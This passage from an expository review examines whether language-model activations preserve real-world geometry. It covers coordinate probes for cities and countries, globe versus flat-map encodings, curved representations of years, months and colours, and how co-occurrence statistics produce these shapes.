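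Weaker information can also be enough. *Lens depth function and k-relative neighborhood graph* (2016) shows that statements about which of three items is the most central determine only the order of points on a line, but an algorithm used such statements to recover 100 points in the plane almost perfectly. In *Local Ordinal Embedding*, Terada and Luxburg (2014) argue that knowing each point's $K$ nearest neighbours suffices as the number of points $n$ goes to infinity. In the plane, $K$ has to grow faster than $\sqrt{n\log n}$, which is about 300 for 10,000 points. Arias-Castro notes that their argument relies on an apparently incomplete proof.

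Activations usually violate the condition on dimensions. The co-occurrence vectors for towns, for example, keep the order of distances but never flatten into a scale copy of the map, however many towns are added. An analyst can still use the theorem to recover approximately the true map, by ranking the distances among enough activations and finding a flat layout with the same ranking.

### Why an exact metric match guarantees a working probe

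Suppose the straight-line distances among $n$ activations are exactly $c$ times the straight-line distances between the items in the world. Then the world coordinates are an affine function of the activations. To prove this, put the world positions, minus their mean, in the rows of $X$, and the activations, minus their mean, in the rows of $H$. Distances determine centred dot products, as in classical multidimensional scaling, so

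$$HH^\top=c^2\,XX^\top.$$

Now choose the weights $W=\frac{1}{c^2}H^\top X(X^\top X)^{-1}$. They give

$$HW=\tfrac{1}{c^2}HH^\top X(X^\top X)^{-1}=XX^\top X(X^\top X)^{-1}=X.$$

Adding the means back gives every position exactly. The inverse exists unless all the items on a flat map lie on one line, in which case a single coordinate along that line replaces the two.

A linear coordinate probe must therefore succeed on these items. The same $W$ also works for a new item if its distances to the fitted items match, because its dot products with them then match too. Many other weights may fit the original items, since activations often have more entries than there are items, but $W$ is the smallest solution, and ridge regression approaches it as the penalty on large weights goes to zero. If the match is slightly off, so that $HH^\top=c^2XX^\top+E$, the positions are wrong by $\frac{1}{c^2}EX(X^\top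 X)^{-1}$, which is small when $E$ is small and the items are well spread out.

### What a failed probe leaves open

A coordinate probe may fail because the network encodes nothing about the layout. It may also fail while many of the relations survive.

Curvature is one reason. The ring of months keeps every distance along the circle, but a linear probe for the month number $m$, from 1 to 12, can do no better than

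$$\hat m = 6.5+3.86\,\sin\!\big(30^\circ\,(m-6.5)\big).$$

This predicts 7.5 for both July and December, and 5.5 for both June and January. In general, for $n$ equally spaced items on a ring,

$$R^2=\frac{6}{(n^2-1)\,\sin^2(\pi/n)},$$

which is 0.63 for twelve months and falls towards 0.61 as $n$ grows. The fault is in the target. Month numbers jump from 12 to 1 at New Year and the ring doesn't, whereas a probe for the sine and cosine of each month's angle would be exact. Bending by itself does little damage. If the twelve months covered only half a circle, month number would be readable with an $R^2$ of 0.98, so a successful probe doesn't show that the geometry is straight.

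The frame may also rotate from one context to the next. Suppose a network represents the same towns in every text, using the same two entries of the activation, but rotates the map by an angle $\theta$ in half of the texts. Distances within each text are preserved exactly, and a probe fitted to one kind of text recovers the coordinates perfectly. If the towns are equally spread in all directions, a probe fitted to both kinds has an $R^2$ of $\cos^2(\theta/2)$, which is 0.5 for a quarter turn and zero for a half turn. RSA within each context would still give a correlation of 1. If the rotated map used different entries of the activation, a probe fitted to both kinds of text could succeed.

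Sometimes a geometry preserves only which points are neighbours. If a network stored the numbers from 1 to 100 at their logarithms, almost every number would keep its two nearest neighbours, but 1 and 2 would be as far apart as 50 and 100. The best linear readout has an $R^2$ of 0.80, yet it predicts about −51 for 1 and 78 for 100. An ordinal match hinders a linear readout less when the network has extra dimensions, as with the co-occurrence vectors.

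Distances in the world may not be Euclidean, and then no set of vectors can reproduce them as straight-line distances. In the cycle of months, for example, January and July are six steps apart, and April and October are each three steps from both. In a Euclidean space, April and October would both have to be the midpoint between January and July, but they are six steps apart. *Recovering metric from full ordinal information* (2015) notes that metric spaces in general have no exact copy in a finite-dimensional Euclidean space. Longitude has a related problem, since Fiji and Samoa are neighbours but their longitudes are about 178 and −172. Probing for three-dimensional positions on the globe removes this jump.

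Finally, coordinate probes can fail when there are too few items. With twelve months and 4,096 numbers per activation, a probe can fit any labels, including shuffled ones, and what it learns from eleven months may not help it predict the twelfth. Comparing distance matrices requires no fitted weights, so it is still usable with short lists if accompanied by a permutation test.

### A good probe score with poor distances

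The guarantee does not hold in reverse, because a probe can be exact even when the activations do not preserve distances. Stretching the map of the four towns north–south left a probe exact while the correlation between distances fell almost to zero. An unrelated feature can push the correlation well below zero. Suppose each town's activation has three numbers: kilometres east, kilometres north, and a dialect code that is 0 in Alder and Cedar and 20 in Birch and Elm. A probe that ignores the third number is exactly right for these towns and any others encoded in the same way. But the two pairs that share a dialect are the diagonals, which are the farthest apart on the map, at 5 km, and the closest together in the activations, where all other pairs are about 20 apart. The correlation between the two sets of distances is −0.86. A language model's activation for a city has to encode a great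 deal besides location, so a milder form of this distortion is probably normal.

A probe's score can also hide missing local detail, because $R^2$ depends mostly on the large-scale layout. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined a transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained to predict planetary orbits. Each input coordinate ranges from −50 to 50 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun, and this range is split into 7,000 bins. Each bin is a token with its own 768-dimensional embedding. The embeddings start random, so the model has to learn from the orbits which bins are next to each other.

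After the model had trained on 20 billion tokens, the best linear readout of position from its embeddings had an $R^2$ of about 0.86 for both coordinates. When Liu and colleagues plotted a circular orbit from these readouts, the points formed four clouds, one for each quadrant, with the arrangement inside each cloud badly distorted. Over the full range of bins, an $R^2$ of 0.86 means a typical error of about 11 Earth–Sun distances, or some 750 bins. The 0.86 may also be slightly too high, because the same tokens seem to have been used for fitting and scoring. Under that procedure, fitting 768 weights to 7,000 random embeddings gives an $R^2$ of about 0.11.

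Gravity depends on the distance between two bodies, so Liu and colleagues argue that a model with such a poor map can't compute the force. In smaller experiments on sine waves, the unexplained share of variance, $1-R^2$, was roughly proportional to $V^{1.33}/D^{1.15}$, where $V$ is the number of bins and $D$ is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Increasing the embedding size beyond about eight dimensions hardly improved the map.

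Supplying the coordinates directly, as continuous numbers, removes the need to learn a map, but this wasn't enough for the model to learn gravity. A model that saw the last 100 positions encoded the shape of the orbit almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When the model saw only two positions, the $R^2$ for the force rose to 0.999. The poor map was therefore one of several obstacles. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the original transformer may store a finer map nonlinearly. Checking whether adjacent bins are nearest neighbours among the embeddings would partly test this, since it needs no linear readout.

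## Cities and countries in language models

Ordinary newspaper text contains enough information to draw a rough map of the United States. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) used latent semantic analysis, which counts which words occur in which documents and compresses the counts into a vector for each word. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. They computed the similarity between the vectors for each pair of the 50 largest US cities, then used multidimensional scaling to turn the similarities into a layout. The cities' coordinates in this layout correlated with their longitudes and latitudes. Louwerse and Zwaan found the same with a simpler measure of how often words occur together, and *Reconstructing Maps from Text* notes that similar methods have worked on novels.

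This is the procedure that rebuilt the rectangle of four towns, and it leaves the same things undetermined. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that the text data gave no absolute locations, so the data could not show which axis was latitude and which was longitude, or whether north and south were swapped.

### Leaving out whole countries

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes to predict the coordinates of far more places, using labels to supply the coordinate frame. The probes' scores rose through the first half of Llama-2's layers and then levelled off. For places around the world, $R^2$ was 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.91 for the largest, and nonlinear probes raised it by at most 0.02. For places within New York City, $R^2$ was only 0.36 for the largest model.

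Gurnee and Tegmark themselves pointed out that a probe could predict locations even if the activations contained no map, only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. The probe could give each feature the latitude and longitude of its country and add them up, which would put every place in the middle of the right country. All the geography would then come from the probe's training labels. Barenholtz calculated that, for the same places, predicting each one at the average position of its country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96, which is higher than for any of the Llama-2 models. A score of 0.91 therefore doesn't show whether the activations contain a map or only country features.

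Holding out whole countries is a better test, since a probe can't learn the position of a country that isn't in its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark measured the result by proximity error, the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the target's true location than the target's own predicted position is. Chance is 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was held out. For US states it rose from 0.12 to 0.19, and for the boroughs of New York from 0.26 to 0.43, which is not far from chance. Held-out countries still tended to land in the right direction, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as weak evidence that the model has its own map and that the probe memorises how to convert it to latitude and longitude.

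Relative position does seem to be preserved here, but possibly only in a weak sense. Suppose Portugal is left out of the probe's training data, and its activations resemble Spain's because texts about the two countries share a lot of vocabulary. The probe will then place Lisbon somewhere in Spain, which is the right direction from the middle of the world map but several hundred kilometres off. This result only requires neighbouring countries to have similar vectors. That similarity is relational information, but it doesn't need a coordinate system, and Gurnee and Tegmark allow that a hierarchy of membership features could produce it.

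Barenholtz held out whole continents, which left the probe fewer nearby places to learn from. On Llama-2-7B, its $R^2$ was then −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, worse than guessing the average. With the Americas held out, the median longitude error was 153 degrees, about the difference between Chicago and Karachi. If the probe had found a network-wide east–west axis, it should have extended across the Atlantic. The probe may instead have relied on features that only sort places within Africa, Asia, Europe and Oceania, which would fit the training data just as well.

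### What static word vectors already contain

Barenholtz mainly objects that much of this decoding doesn't need a network, since static word vectors already reach an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59. These vectors are averaged over the words in a name, so places with the same name get the same vector. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has one fixed vector per Wikipedia article. Each vector is fitted to the words around links to its article and to the articles linked with it. These vectors reached 0.79 for both coordinates, about the same as Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open language model. Llama-2-7B reached 0.89 and 0.90 on the same places.

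The signal comes from associations between place names and other words. The names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Similarity to individual words correlates with the coordinates at up to 0.45.

The transformer improves on word vectors mostly by placing things in the right country more often, and more precisely. Half of Llama-2-7B's predictions were within 758 km of the true location, compared with 2,448 km for the Wikipedia vectors. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe, a set of static word vectors. For longitude, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.05.

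Those correlations understate how much information the activations contain about location within countries. About 96% of the variation in latitude is between countries, so a probe gains little by predicting the rest correctly. When Barenholtz removed everything predictable from the country label and fitted a new probe to what was left, the within-country correlations for Llama-2-7B rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing the remaining structure shared with GloVe lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. The activations therefore contain information about location within countries, some of which can't be recovered by a linear function of GloVe's vectors.

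The objection weakens the inference from a high score on randomly withheld places to a model of the world that goes beyond word associations. It doesn't show that such a model is absent, as Barenholtz himself says, and the Wikipedia vectors have an advantage because each name is already matched to the place it refers to. The objection barely weakens the claim that activations encode which places are near each other. Static vectors encode this too, by the same standard, and learning it from word associations doesn't make it less relational.

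### Distances between countries

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) measured distances directly. They used two fairly small language models, DeBERTa-v2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion. They put each city's name into the prompt "The latitude and longitude of … is" and averaged the activations over all tokens to get the city's vector. They then compared 100 countries, locating each at the average position of its cities. For this they used one matrix of real distances over the Earth's surface and another of distances between activations, computed in three ways.

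For each country they calculated Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation, between its row in one matrix and its row in the other:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{concordant pairs}-\text{discordant pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

For France, say, Spain and Japan are a concordant pair if the activations also put Spain closer.

| Distance between activations | Mean $\tau$ | Implied triplet agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.202 | 60% |
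| Cosine | 0.207 | 60% |
| Euclidean | 0.213 | 61% |

The last column is $(1+\tau)/2$, ignoring ties. Chance is 50%, so these values are far from an ordinal match, let alone a metric one. The choice of distance makes little difference.

Only 5 of 20 countries had a $\tau$ that was significant at the 5% level, though chance alone would give about one. The low count may partly reflect a small sample. In the textbook test, $\tau$ must reach only about 0.13 to be significant with 99 other countries, but about 0.33 with 19, so the tests probably covered just the 20. Chen and colleagues concede that the analysis is neither very robust nor conclusive.

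Yet linear coordinate probes on the same two models produced recognisable maps, which improved little after the twelfth layer. Small nonlinear networks outperformed the linear probes, especially on GPT-Neo, but did not do so in Llama-2.

The two results are compatible, as they were for the towns with a dialect code, because a probe can ignore features that distort the raw distances. Suppose a country's vector consists of $p$ unrelated, normally distributed features of equal strength, two of which are its position east and north. The correlation between squared distances in the vectors and on the map is then

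$$r=\sqrt{2/p}.$$

With 17 features, $r$ is 0.34, which corresponds to a $\tau$ of roughly 0.2, about what Chen and colleagues found. A linear probe would still recover both coordinates perfectly, although location would make up only 2/17 (12%) of the variance.

The other features seem to include the kind of place and the length of its name. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the strongest directions in Llama-2's activations separate kinds of place, such as cities and natural landmarks. When Karkada and colleagues plotted the geometry of US states in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they left out the strongest pattern because it reflected whether a state's name has two tokens, as "West Virginia" does. Chen and colleagues averaged over all tokens, which may let the length of a name affect the vector even more.

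Training can make the geographic part stronger. *Location-Aware Language Models via Secondary Embeddings* (2026) describes extra pretraining that adds location to a model's embeddings, and reports a strong correlation between embedding distances and real ones. This shows that raw embedding distances can be deliberately trained to match geography, but not that ordinary training has this effect.

### Moving a city inside the network

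Chen and colleagues also tested whether the encoded location affects the output. They took a city's activation $h$ at a middle layer and repeatedly changed it along the gradient of the probe's error $\mathcal L$,

$$h_{t+1}=h_t-\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial h_t},$$

so that the probe's prediction moved towards the city's true position. Reversing the sign moved it away.

One experiment tested how changing cities' encoded positions affected a classifier trained to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. The classifier's accuracy rose as the encoded positions improved and fell as they got worse, while random changes had no effect. Moving Tokyo's encoded position to Buenos Aires raised the scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan, China and South Korea, but not enough to change the answer. A shared geography would explain why the scores of whole regions moved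 together, but so would a separate feature for each continent. Because the classifier was added for the experiment, the result shows that the change reaches the last layer, but not that GPT-Neo itself relies on the encoded positions.

The other experiment tested GPT-Neo's own prediction of the next word after "… is located in the country of". Moving the activations eighty steps towards the true position raised accuracy by 0.0018, and moving them eighty steps away lowered it by 0.50, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the model was already close to its best. The gain was statistically significant, but the large loss is harder to interpret, because pushing an activation far enough in almost any direction will break a network, and this experiment had no random change of the same size for comparison.

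On balance, there is reasonable evidence that GPT-Neo's output depends on directions that encode location. The experiments don't test whether it depends on the distances between cities. Testing that would require an intervention that changes how far apart two cities are in the activations, and a question whose answer should change as a result.

### A flat map or a globe?

These analyses treat latitude and longitude as a flat grid, which distorts distances on the Earth in two ways. A degree of longitude is about 111 km at the equator but only 56 km at the latitude of Oslo. Longitude also jumps from 180 to −180 degrees between Fiji and Samoa, so a probe trained on squared error is penalized as if the two were very far apart.

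Chen and colleagues replaced the squared error with the great-circle distance between the predicted and true positions, which is the length of the shortest path over the surface. For latitudes $\varphi_1,\varphi_2$ and longitudes $\lambda_1,\lambda_2$ on a sphere of radius $r$, it is

$$2r\arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\tfrac{\varphi_1-\varphi_2}{2}+\cos\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2\,\sin^2\tfrac{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}{2}}.$$

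The resulting maps looked better, with China and Japan separated instead of overlapping. For DeBERTa, moving activations by the gradient of this new error also raised the country classifier's accuracy by an extra 0.025. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models learn the real geometry of the Earth and not just two numbers. This conclusion seems too strong, since the probe still outputs a latitude and a longitude. The better maps may only show that the new error measure penalises the right mistakes.

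*There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024) takes a more direct approach, using linear probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to predict the three-dimensional positions of places on a globe. It excludes about 7,000 places whose country the model got wrong. On held-out places, the average error was 535 miles (861 km) in a straight line through the Earth, which at this range is less than a mile shorter than the distance over the surface.

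The probes don't determine which shape the activations have, because either shape could satisfy both probes. Suppose a network encodes only a globe, and its places are spread evenly along one parallel from California to eastern Australia, an arc of about 275 degrees. The best linear prediction of longitude from the globe's coordinates then has an $R^2$ of 0.90. The flat probe does this well because the seam falls in the Pacific, where there are few places to get wrong. A fairer test would compare the distances between activations with both the flat and great-circle distance tables, focusing on pairs of places on opposite sides of the Pacific, where the tables differ most.

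Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, find geographic structure in text-embedding-004, an older Google model available only through an interface that returns embeddings. They define an axis by summing the differences between the embeddings of a few pairs of places at opposite extremes, then rank other places by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and this axis. With two pairs, the rank correlation $\tau$ was 0.62 with true latitude and 0.80 with longitude. This method fits no weights, so the geography must be fairly prominent in the embeddings. It still makes some large errors, such as placing the Statue of Liberty far from New York, perhaps because there are many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

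They then split the world's cities into three stretches. The value of $\tau$ was 0.79 from Manhattan east to Budapest, 0.45 from Budapest to Tokyo, and 0.85 from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. If the axis for the last stretch runs from Tokyo to Manhattan, the result would be hard to explain with a flat layout. On a flat map, that direction leads west through Europe, and Los Angeles lies beyond Manhattan, so American cities should come out in reverse order. Feuerstein and colleagues suggest that the embeddings may represent longitude as a circle. But each input also contained the country's name, and a gradual shift from Tokyo-like to Manhattan-like cities would give the same order without a closed circle.

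### Seven tasks on the same cities

In natural text, geography always comes with languages, currencies and spelling conventions. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, avoided this by training small transformers only on geometric facts about 5,075 real cities, each named with a random number. A training line for the distance task is "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", where 769 is the distance in tenths of a degree on a flat map. The network received no coordinates. Park first tried a spherical world, but chose a flat one so that linear probes could read the result.

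There were seven tasks, and each constrains the layout of the cities differently. The third column follows from the definitions of the tasks.

| Task | Answer | Changes to the map that leave all answers the same | Activations when trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | number | shift, rotation, reflection | threads |
| Perimeter | number | shift, rotation, reflection | often a sheet |
| Angle | degrees | also resizing | sheet |
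| Triangle area | number | shift, rotation, reflection, shear | arcs |
| Compass direction | one of eight | shift, resizing | clusters |
| City inside a polygon | yes or no | any invertible affine map | diffuse |
| Two lines cross | yes or no | any invertible affine map | failed to learn |

Coordinate probes reached an $R^2$ close to 1 on every single-task network except the one for crossing lines. The activations of the six networks with high scores look very different, though, when Park plots them along the directions in which they vary most. In the distance-only network, the cities lie along thin threads, and the map appears only after a probe has picked out the right directions.

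This is odd, because distances determine the map almost completely. Park doesn't explain the threads, and the ambiguity of the task can't be the reason, since perimeters leave the same ambiguity and often produce a sheet. But training a network on distances doesn't guarantee a distance-preserving encoding, because the network outputs the digits of a distance after several nonlinear steps, and the straight-line distance between two activations doesn't have to match the answer. The shape was essentially fixed after the first 15% of training, while accuracy kept improving, so whatever determines the shape acts early.

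Networks trained on several tasks were much more alike than networks trained on one. Park compared them with CKA, a similarity measure that is sensitive to overall geometry. CKA between single-task networks fell as low as 0.48, and the distance network was the least similar to the rest. Between networks trained on two tasks each, CKA averaged about 0.85 even when they had no task in common, and a third task barely raised it in the later layers. The 0.85 indicates real agreement, because shuffled cities would score below 0.06 with about 4,500 cities and only 256 numbers per city. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the world map was visible in the strongest directions without any probe. Even the crossing-lines task became learnable when Park paired it with any other task.

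One proposed explanation is that fewer encodings can serve many tasks than can serve one. The table suggests that this explanation is incomplete, because distances alone determine the map as tightly as distances and areas together. Adding areas therefore rules out no further layouts, so it must make some encodings of the same layout easier to learn or more useful than others.

### Adding cities after training

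Park then placed 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the middle of the Atlantic and trained the seven-task network further on 100,000 questions about them from a single task, mixed with some older data. If the network uses one map for all tasks, learning about Atlantis through one task should let it use those cities in the others.

Training on distances taught the network to answer only distance questions about Atlantis, even though distances to three well-placed anchors are in principle enough to fix a new city's position, and the training data contained far more than three per city. Training on angles improved its answers on all the tasks.

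Training on distances alongside another task even hurt performance. Park expected a network trained on two tasks to do as well on each question type as the better of the two single-task networks, but combinations that included distance consistently fell short of this. In these networks, a coordinate probe fitted only to the original cities also misplaced Atlantis, with errors nearly ten times as large as in networks trained on other tasks. A network that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed it as accurately as any other city, so the location itself wasn't the problem. Doubling the width of the network didn't remove the effect.

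Park proposes that training on distances stores the new cities in directions that the other tasks don't use, which would also explain the probe's errors. The evidence is correlational, and the networks are far smaller than a language model. But if the proposal is right, the seven-task network also represents geography outside the map that a probe finds, and a network can compute the distance from a new city to every other city without representing the new city on that map.

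## Years, months and colours: distance measured along a curve

The studies of cities measured the straight-line distance between two activations. This works poorly for features such as years, months and colours, whose vectors tend to lie along a curve. Suppose a network places consecutive years from 1900 to 1999 one unit apart along a hairpin-shaped curve, with a gap of 3 units between the two arms. In a straight line, 1900 is as close to 1999 as it is to 1903. Along the curve, 1903 is 3 units from 1900 and 1999 is 99 units away.

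The length of the shortest path along the curve is the geodesic distance. Researchers have only a scatter of activations and not the curve itself, so they estimate the path with a nearest-neighbour graph:

1. Connect each activation to its $K$ nearest neighbours.
2. Give each connection its straight-line length.
3. Take the distance between two activations to be the length of the shortest route through the connections.

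This works because a smooth curve is nearly straight over short stretches. The usual choice of $K$ is the smallest value that keeps the graph connected. Even then, the graph can contain shortcuts between distant parts of the curve. With $K=10$, years on one arm of the hairpin connect to years on the other, and the estimated distance between 1900 and 1999 drops from 99 to 3.

### When path lengths match

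In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) work out when these path lengths match distances in the world. They define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them. The feature "date" is the set of days in the year, with distance counted the shorter way round. A yes-or-no feature is a single point.

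Let $\phi(z)$ be the network's vector for the value $z$, rescaled to length 1. Modell and his co-authors make two hypotheses. The first is that $\phi$ is continuous and gives different values different vectors. This is enough for the topology to match (for the closed and bounded sets they consider), so a cycle of values becomes a loop of vectors. The second is that, for values close together, cosine similarity depends only on their distance:

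$$\cos\big(\phi(z),\phi(z')\big)=g\big(d(z,z')^2\big),\qquad g'(0)<0,$$

with $g$ smooth. The important part is that the same $g$ applies everywhere on the curve, so a step of one day reduces the similarity equally in March and in October. Nothing is assumed about values far apart.

The theorem is that any path through the values, of length $L$, then corresponds to a path through the vectors of length $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,L$. In other words, distances along the curve are a scale copy of distances in the feature. The proof starts from a single short step. The vectors have length 1, so

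$$\|\phi(z)-\phi(z')\|^2=2-2\cos\big(\phi(z),\phi(z')\big)=2\big(g(0)-g(d^2)\big)\approx-2g'(0)\,d^2 .$$

A short step of length $d$ therefore becomes a step of about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$. If we cut the path into $n$ equal pieces, the error in each piece is at most of order $(L/n)^2$, so the total error is at most of order $L^2/n$ and vanishes as $n$ grows.

For example, if the similarity is $e^{-d^2/50}$, the constant is 0.2, so two values 10 apart should be 2 apart along the curve. The straight-line distance between them is only 1.32, but dividing the interval into ten steps of 1 and adding the straight-line distance for each step gives 1.99.

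Modell and colleagues suggest that networks bend features because this lets later layers compute more with linear operations. If the vector contains $z$, $z^2$ and $z^3$ in separate directions, a linear readout can produce any cubic function of $z$. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) considers another possible reason, that the curvature makes related features from different domains easier to compare.

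### Tests on colours, years and dates

Modell and colleagues tested colours and dates with an OpenAI model that turns text into 3,072 numbers. To test years, they used activations from the seventh layer of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They isolated the part that encodes years by using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

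The years passed the topological test. Ranking them by path length from 1900 put them almost exactly in order, with a Spearman correlation above 0.99. It is harder to determine whether path lengths are proportional to distances in the feature.

| Feature | Distance tried | Fit with path length |
|---|---|---|
| Years | difference in years | not a regular straight line |
| Years | difference in $\log(2019-\text{year})$ | Pearson 0.99 |
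| Dates | days, the shorter way round | Pearson 0.97 |
| Colours | angle on the colour wheel | "weakly plausible" |

The first distance for years failed because recent years are more spread out along the curve. The revised distance allows for this, making the step from 1998 to 1999 almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. It uses 2019 as its reference year because GPT-2 was released that year. The theorem's second hypothesis also looked more plausible with this distance. Cosine similarity fell as distance grew from zero, and a measure of how completely distance determines similarity was 0.84 out of a maximum of 1.

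For dates that are far apart, cosine similarity stopped tracking calendar distance, which the theorem allows. The colour result is weaker than it appears in the table, because Modell and colleagues had already removed pale and very bright colours, names that might refer to fruits or gemstones, and some further outliers. Hue may also be the wrong measure of distance between colours. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) instead uses LAB, a colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look to people.

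### Choosing the distance after seeing the data

The revised distance for years was chosen after the first one failed, which weakens the test. Along a single curve, some distance always fits perfectly, because one can define the distance between two years as the path length between their vectors. The claim that the vectors preserve distance is informative only if the distance is simple or was specified beforehand.

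The correlation of 0.99 is good evidence that the scale stretches towards the present, but only weak evidence that the stretch is logarithmic. If the logarithmic distance were exactly right, the rejected difference in years would still correlate with path length at 0.93, and a distance based on the square root of $2019-\text{year}$ would reach 0.98. The 4,950 distances between pairs of the 100 years are also not independent, because each adds up some of the same 99 steps between consecutive years. If those steps varied at random, with a standard deviation as large as their mean, the distances would still have a correlation of about 0.99 with those between evenly spaced years.

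The revised formula is more plausible because it has no parameter tuned to the data and because other models show something similar. *The Other Mind* (2025) compared the average activity of neurons that respond to years with the logarithm of each year's distance from 2025. In Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, the fit for past years had an $R^2$ of 0.756 in one late layer. This supports a compressed scale for the past, although the paper measured average neuron activity rather than distances between activations.

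Modell and colleagues made other choices besides the formula. The text embeddings matched a simple distance only after being reduced to the few directions in which they vary most. Modell and colleagues doubt that the discarded directions are just noise, because these often show clear structure. They also say that the graphs often need pruning by hand to remove short circuits. A stricter test would be to fix all these choices on one model and score them on another. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) takes a partial step towards this by comparing several candidate distances and checking the results against a control task.

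### How co-occurrence produces circles

Karkada and colleagues explain how such curves could arise. They assume that how often two words co-occur depends only on the distance between them. This assumption is especially simple for months. Two months $m$ steps apart have normalised co-occurrence $C(m)$, so each row of the 12 by 12 table is the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves, and they determine the word embeddings.

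To see this, multiply the table $M$ by a wave $v$ that goes up and down $n$ times a year, with $v_i=\cos(30^\circ n\,i)$ for month $i$:

$$(Mv)_i=\sum_m C(m)\cos\big(30^\circ n(i+m)\big)=\underbrace{\Big[\sum_m C(m)\cos(30^\circ n\,m)\Big]}_{\lambda_n}\cos(30^\circ n\,i).$$

The sum runs over the twelve possible shifts. The sine terms cancel because $C(m)=C(-m)$. Multiplying by the table has only rescaled the wave, so the wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_n$. The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue. Together they give month $i$ the coordinates

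$$\sqrt{\lambda_n/6}\,\big(\cos(30^\circ n\,i),\ \sin(30^\circ n\,i)\big).$$

For $n=1$ these are twelve points on a circle, in calendar order. Higher values of $n$ add ripples in other directions.

If co-occurrence between months $m$ apart falls off as $e^{-m/3}$, the once-a-year circle accounts for 60% of the variance among the months and the twice-a-year pair for 16%. A plot of the two strongest directions therefore shows a circle, and adding a third shows the curve bending out of that plane. Straight-line distances understate the longer intervals, as they do on the plain ring of months, but distances summed month by month along the curve are proportional to the time between months.

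Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential fall-off of this kind describes both months and years on Wikipedia well. Strictly, this fall-off violates the second hypothesis of Modell and colleagues, because it makes the squared distance between vectors grow in proportion to the interval, not to its square. Halving the steps therefore makes the path about 1.4 times as long, and a continuous curve would have infinite length. Dropping the high-frequency waves smooths the curve and makes its length finite, which may be one reason why Modell and colleagues had to keep only a few directions.

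Years don't wrap around, so their waves don't complete a whole number of cycles over the range, and the curve stays open. Plotting any two components against each other should give a Lissajous curve, the figure traced by two oscillations at right angles, and word embeddings trained on Wikipedia produced these curves. The theory also explains why linear probes can recover the year from a curve. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each additional wave improves the approximation.

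The two accounts disagree about the spacing of years. If co-occurrence depended only on the interval between years, every one-year step would be equally long, but in GPT-2 recent years are farther apart. Karkada and colleagues themselves found another departure from the symmetry, with kinks in the curve at the two world wars, which so many Wikipedia articles discuss.

### Removing the months' co-occurrences

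One might expect the circle to disappear if no two months ever occurred together. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance, which made their 12 by 12 block of the normalised table zero. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors closely matched the co-occurrences that had been deleted. (They left "May" out when finding the circle's directions, because it is also a verb.)

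The information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Ten strongly seasonal words, together with the twelve months, were enough to recover the circle, while number words such as "one" and "seventeen" were not. In their model, each word becomes more or less frequent with the time of year $t$:

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\big(1+g(t-t_i)\big),$$

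where $t_i$ is the word's peak season and $g$ is now a bump centred on zero. Averaging over the year gives co-occurrences that depend only on the interval between two words' peaks, so the symmetry is a consequence of the model and no longer an assumption. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, whereas deleting the months changes only 144 entries. The result does require limited dimensions. In the idealised theory, an embedding with as many dimensions as words would reproduce the zeros too.

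This is strong evidence about word embeddings. For language models, the evidence is only that months and years in Gemma 2 2B have the predicted shapes, since nobody retrained Gemma on altered text. The theory also leaves out the effect of context in language models. When the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer.

### Comparing activations with outputs

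A curve in the activations might still have no effect on what the model does. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared distances between activations with distances between the model's answers. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at layer 28 and the probability the model gave each weekday. They averaged both over all questions with the same answer, then drew one smooth curve through the average activations and another through the average probabilities.

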